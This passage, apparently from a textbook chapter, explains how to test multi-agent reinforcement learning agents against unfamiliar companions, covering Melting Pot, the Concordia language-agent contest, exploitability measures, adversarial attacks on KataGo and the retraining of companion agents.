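| Apple gathering | Independent | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

On both maps, the independent learners did slightly better than the other agents when playing with their own partners, so a builder who went by training scores would have chosen them, even though they did much worse with strangers. Apple gathering requires no coordination, so changing partners made almost no difference there.

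The matrix can show a pattern that the average does not. Suppose two of three runs in the original stag hunt learn to hunt stag and the third learns to hunt hare. The total reward is 8 for two stag hunters, 4 for two hare hunters and 2 for a mixed pair, so the loss is 40%. But the two stag-hunting runs still get the full 8 when paired with each other, and only pairings with the third run fall short. The total also doesn't show that in a mixed pair the hare hunter gets the whole 2 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

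Agents can also pass this test because they all have the same fault. If every run in the prisoner's dilemma learns to defect, every entry is 2 and the loss is zero. To catch habits that one training method always produces, Ni and colleagues describe *inter-algorithm cross-play*, which pairs agents trained by different methods. These agents may still share a fault if they trained on the same reward.

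### Melting Pot

Held-out companions can behave in ways that the learner's own training would never produce. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a public collection of tests with such companions. Each test combines a *substrate* (the map, objects and rules) with a *background population* of companions. Researchers can train the agents under test, called *focal agents*, in the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but not with the background population. The focal agents can't learn during the test.

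Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to building self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be rare or common on the road. In *visitor* tests, the focal agents are a minority among the companions, and in *resident* tests they are the majority. A third kind, *universalisation*, fills every place with copies of one focal agent to see what happens if everyone behaves like it. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group of agents averaged 237.9 together but only 1.5 in this test, because its members had specialised and relied on one another for the other jobs.

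The companions are also trained agents. The designers decide how a companion should behave, reward it for events in the game that lead to this behaviour, and then watch it play 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaves as intended. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write a script that switches between them. One such companion cleans a river only while others are cleaning.

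The designers can build companions to test for skills that no current agent has. In one game, two agents have to trust each other to guard the two entrances to a shared orchard and not to overpick it. The designers couldn't train agents to do this, so they penalised each companion for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each companion then reliably guards its own side, so a focal agent that is capable of trust has a partner it can rely on.

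The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, once on each agent's own reward and once on a reward shared equally by the group. These are the results for one of the algorithms, OPRE:

| Game | Companions | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Those from training | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag hunt | Mostly stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
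| Stag hunt | Mostly hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Those from training | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Unconditional cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Cleanup | Those from training | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Cleanup | One held-out population | 330.6 | 290.7 |

In all three games, the shared reward gives better results in training but worse results in the tests shown. Leibo and colleagues explain that agents with a shared reward learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This explanation fits the result with hare hunters, but not the poor scores among stag hunters and unconditional cooperators.

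How the test is scored may explain part of the rest. The test counts only the focal agents' payoffs, but an agent trained on the group's reward has no reason to secure a payoff for itself rather than for a companion. Leibo and colleagues also measured the companions' payoffs and found them higher on average beside agents trained on a shared reward. The stated aim of the test with unconditional cooperators is for the visitor to exploit them, so the 28.2 is a warning to a designer who wants a considerate agent.

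A training score can also be too low, as in Cleanup. Agents trained on their own reward scored zero together because none of them cleaned the river. In the held-out population, even an agent that acted at random scored 69.1, so its companions were evidently doing the cleaning. The trained agents' score of 330.6 there shows that they were good at picking apples, but they depended on others to clean the river.

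### What a benchmark score can hide

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 tests. The simplest of the three algorithms moved from last place to first, probably because the researchers had added a component that rescales rewards during training. In several groups of games, including team cooking and rock-paper-scissors, all the agents scored close to random. The paper attributes the very low cooking scores to training without the extra rewards for intermediate steps that most earlier studies used.

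Random agents were a useful comparison. In one cooking test, the random agent did better than all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of companions who could cook. Without that comparison, a builder might have credited the trained agents with soup that their companions made.

To compare games with different payoffs, Agapiou and colleagues convert each result x to a scale from 0 to 1:

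- score = (x − worst agent's result) / (best agent's result − worst agent's result)

This can make poor agents look good. If the worst agent gets −100, a selfish agent gets 0 and the best agent gets 5, the selfish agent scores 0.95, even if mutual cooperation would have earned 200. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in a coin-collecting game. The random agent did so badly that every trained agent received a high score, though none had learned to cooperate.

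A public contest exposed another weakness. Twenty-three teams entered agents in the Melting Pot contest, and the organisers tested them on 51 held-out scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results by estimating each entry's abilities from its scores and from labels for the social skills each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to do well where no such skill was needed, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at particular kinds of cooperation. The winner had used hand-written rules for specific substrates, which was possible because the teams knew the substrates, even though the companions were kept secret. The estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need refining.

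### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest of 2024 gave language models the same kind of test. Its agents negotiate and make plans in ordinary text, and a program called the game master determines what happens as a result. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance, and contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

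All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by using a bigger one. The teams wrote the code around the model, which could give the agent a memory, do calculations or rearrange the model's input. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out ones, some with companions who were not inclined to cooperate. The leading agents also played with one another in a final round.

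The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline the organisers call the rational agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them.

Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, so their agents may have overfitted to the public companions. For that reason, and because the scores come from a single small model from 2024, 0.426 is a poor estimate of what language models can do. The gap between the public and held-out scores is more useful to a builder because it appeared even though nobody had retrained the model. Repeatedly adjusting the code around a model can also overfit an agent to its companions.

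### Searching for the most harmful companion

A collection of held-out companions can miss a weakness that only unusual behaviour triggers. The builder can instead freeze the learner and train a new companion to take advantage of it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the amount such a companion can gain is called *exploitability*. Lanctot and colleagues use a version for any number of players, NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching alone to its best response:

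- NashConv = Σ_i (player i's reward from its best response − player i's current reward)

If both players in rock-paper-scissors play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, they break even on average. Either could gain 1/4 per game by always playing paper, so NashConv is 1/2. At the equilibrium, it is zero.

The best-known example of a strong self-play agent with such a weakness is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Beginning in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against it. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though the attacker was weak at ordinary Go. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones, and a human expert learned to win the same way.

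In 2024, a team including some of the same researchers tried three defences: training on hand-made positions of this kind, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all of them. Finding a weakness is therefore much easier than removing it, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

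Outside zero-sum games, the companion that gains the most may not be the one that does the most harm, so a builder should search for both. If the learner always hunts stag, a companion that maximises its own payoff hunts stag too, and the first search finds no problem. A companion rewarded for lowering the learner's payoff hunts hare. The learner then gets 0, although it could have guaranteed itself 2 by hunting hare. The companion also gives up 2 of its own payoff, so the builder has to judge whether anyone would accept that loss to harm the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, both searches find the defecting exploiter described earlier, and self-interest is enough to make that threat likely.

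A search may find nothing only because the searcher is too weak. Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly against Melting Pot's companions to estimate the best possible scores. In King of the Hill, where two teams fight for control of an area, the exploiters scored about −990 against one team of companions, while a team trained by ordinary self-play scored −3.2. The exploiters had faced skilled opponents from the start of training, whereas the self-play team had started against opponents as unskilled as itself.

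How well an exploiter does also depends on the algorithm used to train it. In Agapiou and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tests, exploiters trained with one algorithm did no better than random, while those trained with another did very well against the same companions. A builder should therefore try at least two algorithms, and start some searches from a policy that already plays well.

### Retraining the companions under the new reward

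A search for harmful companions doesn't show how ordinary companions would respond to a change in the learner's reward. To find out, the builder can repeat the check described earlier for fixed companions, in which a separate copy of the companions adapts to each learner, and then test both learners with both sets of companions. The companions keep their own rewards unless they are meant to be copies of the learner.

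The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma show why all four combinations are worth testing. In the stag hunt, the companions are separate agents that maximise their own payoff, while in the prisoner's dilemma they are copies of the learner. The table gives the learner's material payoff.

| Game | Learner | Companions adapted to w = 0 | Companions adapted to w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | w = 0 | 2 | 2 |
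| Stag hunt | w = 0.7 | 0 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | w = 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | w = 0.7 | 0 | 3 |

As before, the new reward looks worse among the old companions and better once they have adapted. The last column also shows whether the improvement would persist. In the stag hunt, a designer who went back to w = 0 after everyone had adapted would get 2 instead of 4. But in the prisoner's dilemma, going back would get the designer 5 instead of 3, so the improvement would persist only if nobody could change one agent's reward separately.

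King of the Hill gives some idea of how much the companions' training can matter. Its designers trained some opposing teams on the true reward, for holding the area, and others on a reward for knocking out opponents while holding it. The same self-play team played all of them under the true rules.

| Opponents' algorithm | Opponents' reward in training | Score of the team under test |
|---|---|---|
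| V-MPO | The true reward | −3.2 |
| V-MPO | Knocking out opponents while in control | −155.9 |
| A3C | Knocking out opponents while in control | 627.8 |

V-MPO opponents trained on the second reward learned to wait where the other team re-enters the game, and the team under test did worse against them. But switching the opponents' algorithm changed the result far more than switching their reward. A builder who retrains companions with only one algorithm could mistake a quirk of that algorithm for an effect of the reward. This experiment also covers only part of the test, since the opponents hadn't adapted to the team they faced.

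The builder also has to decide how long the companions can adapt. Measuring the learner's payoff at several points helps, because a reward may work well at first and badly later.

### Whose assumptions the test inherits

Held-out companions are new to the learner, but their designer still chose what to reward them for. If the designer didn't think of a companion that bears a grudge, it will be missing from both the training and the test. The problem is worse when the designer draws the training and test companions from the same distribution of rewards, because the test then shows only that the learner can handle other companions from that distribution.

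Testing the agent with others built by several teams helps, because the teams are unlikely to share every assumption. The final round of the Concordia contest did this, but its agents all ran on the same language model, and their designers all knew how the organisers would score them.

A search for the most harmful companion goes further, since it doesn't assume that companions want anything in particular. It is still limited to the actions the simulator allows, and it doesn't show how common such a companion would be. Retraining the companions addresses the circularity most directly, because their behaviour can change with the learner's reward. The designer still has to choose what the companions want and how they learn, so the quality of the result depends on those choices.

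People bring their own motives and ways of learning, so testing with them removes more of the designer's assumptions than any simulated test. But short sessions can miss a lot. The professional testers in Capture the Flag needed time to work out the agents' routes, and people in the Overcooked kitchens changed their habits as they played. A builder should therefore bring some people back for repeated sessions and pay others to look for ways to beat the agent.

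Even a long study can't show how people will behave once the agent is common. Drivers may learn, for example, to cut in on cars that always yield. A company can release its cars in stages, record how other drivers respond at each stage, and use the recordings to make new held-out companions.
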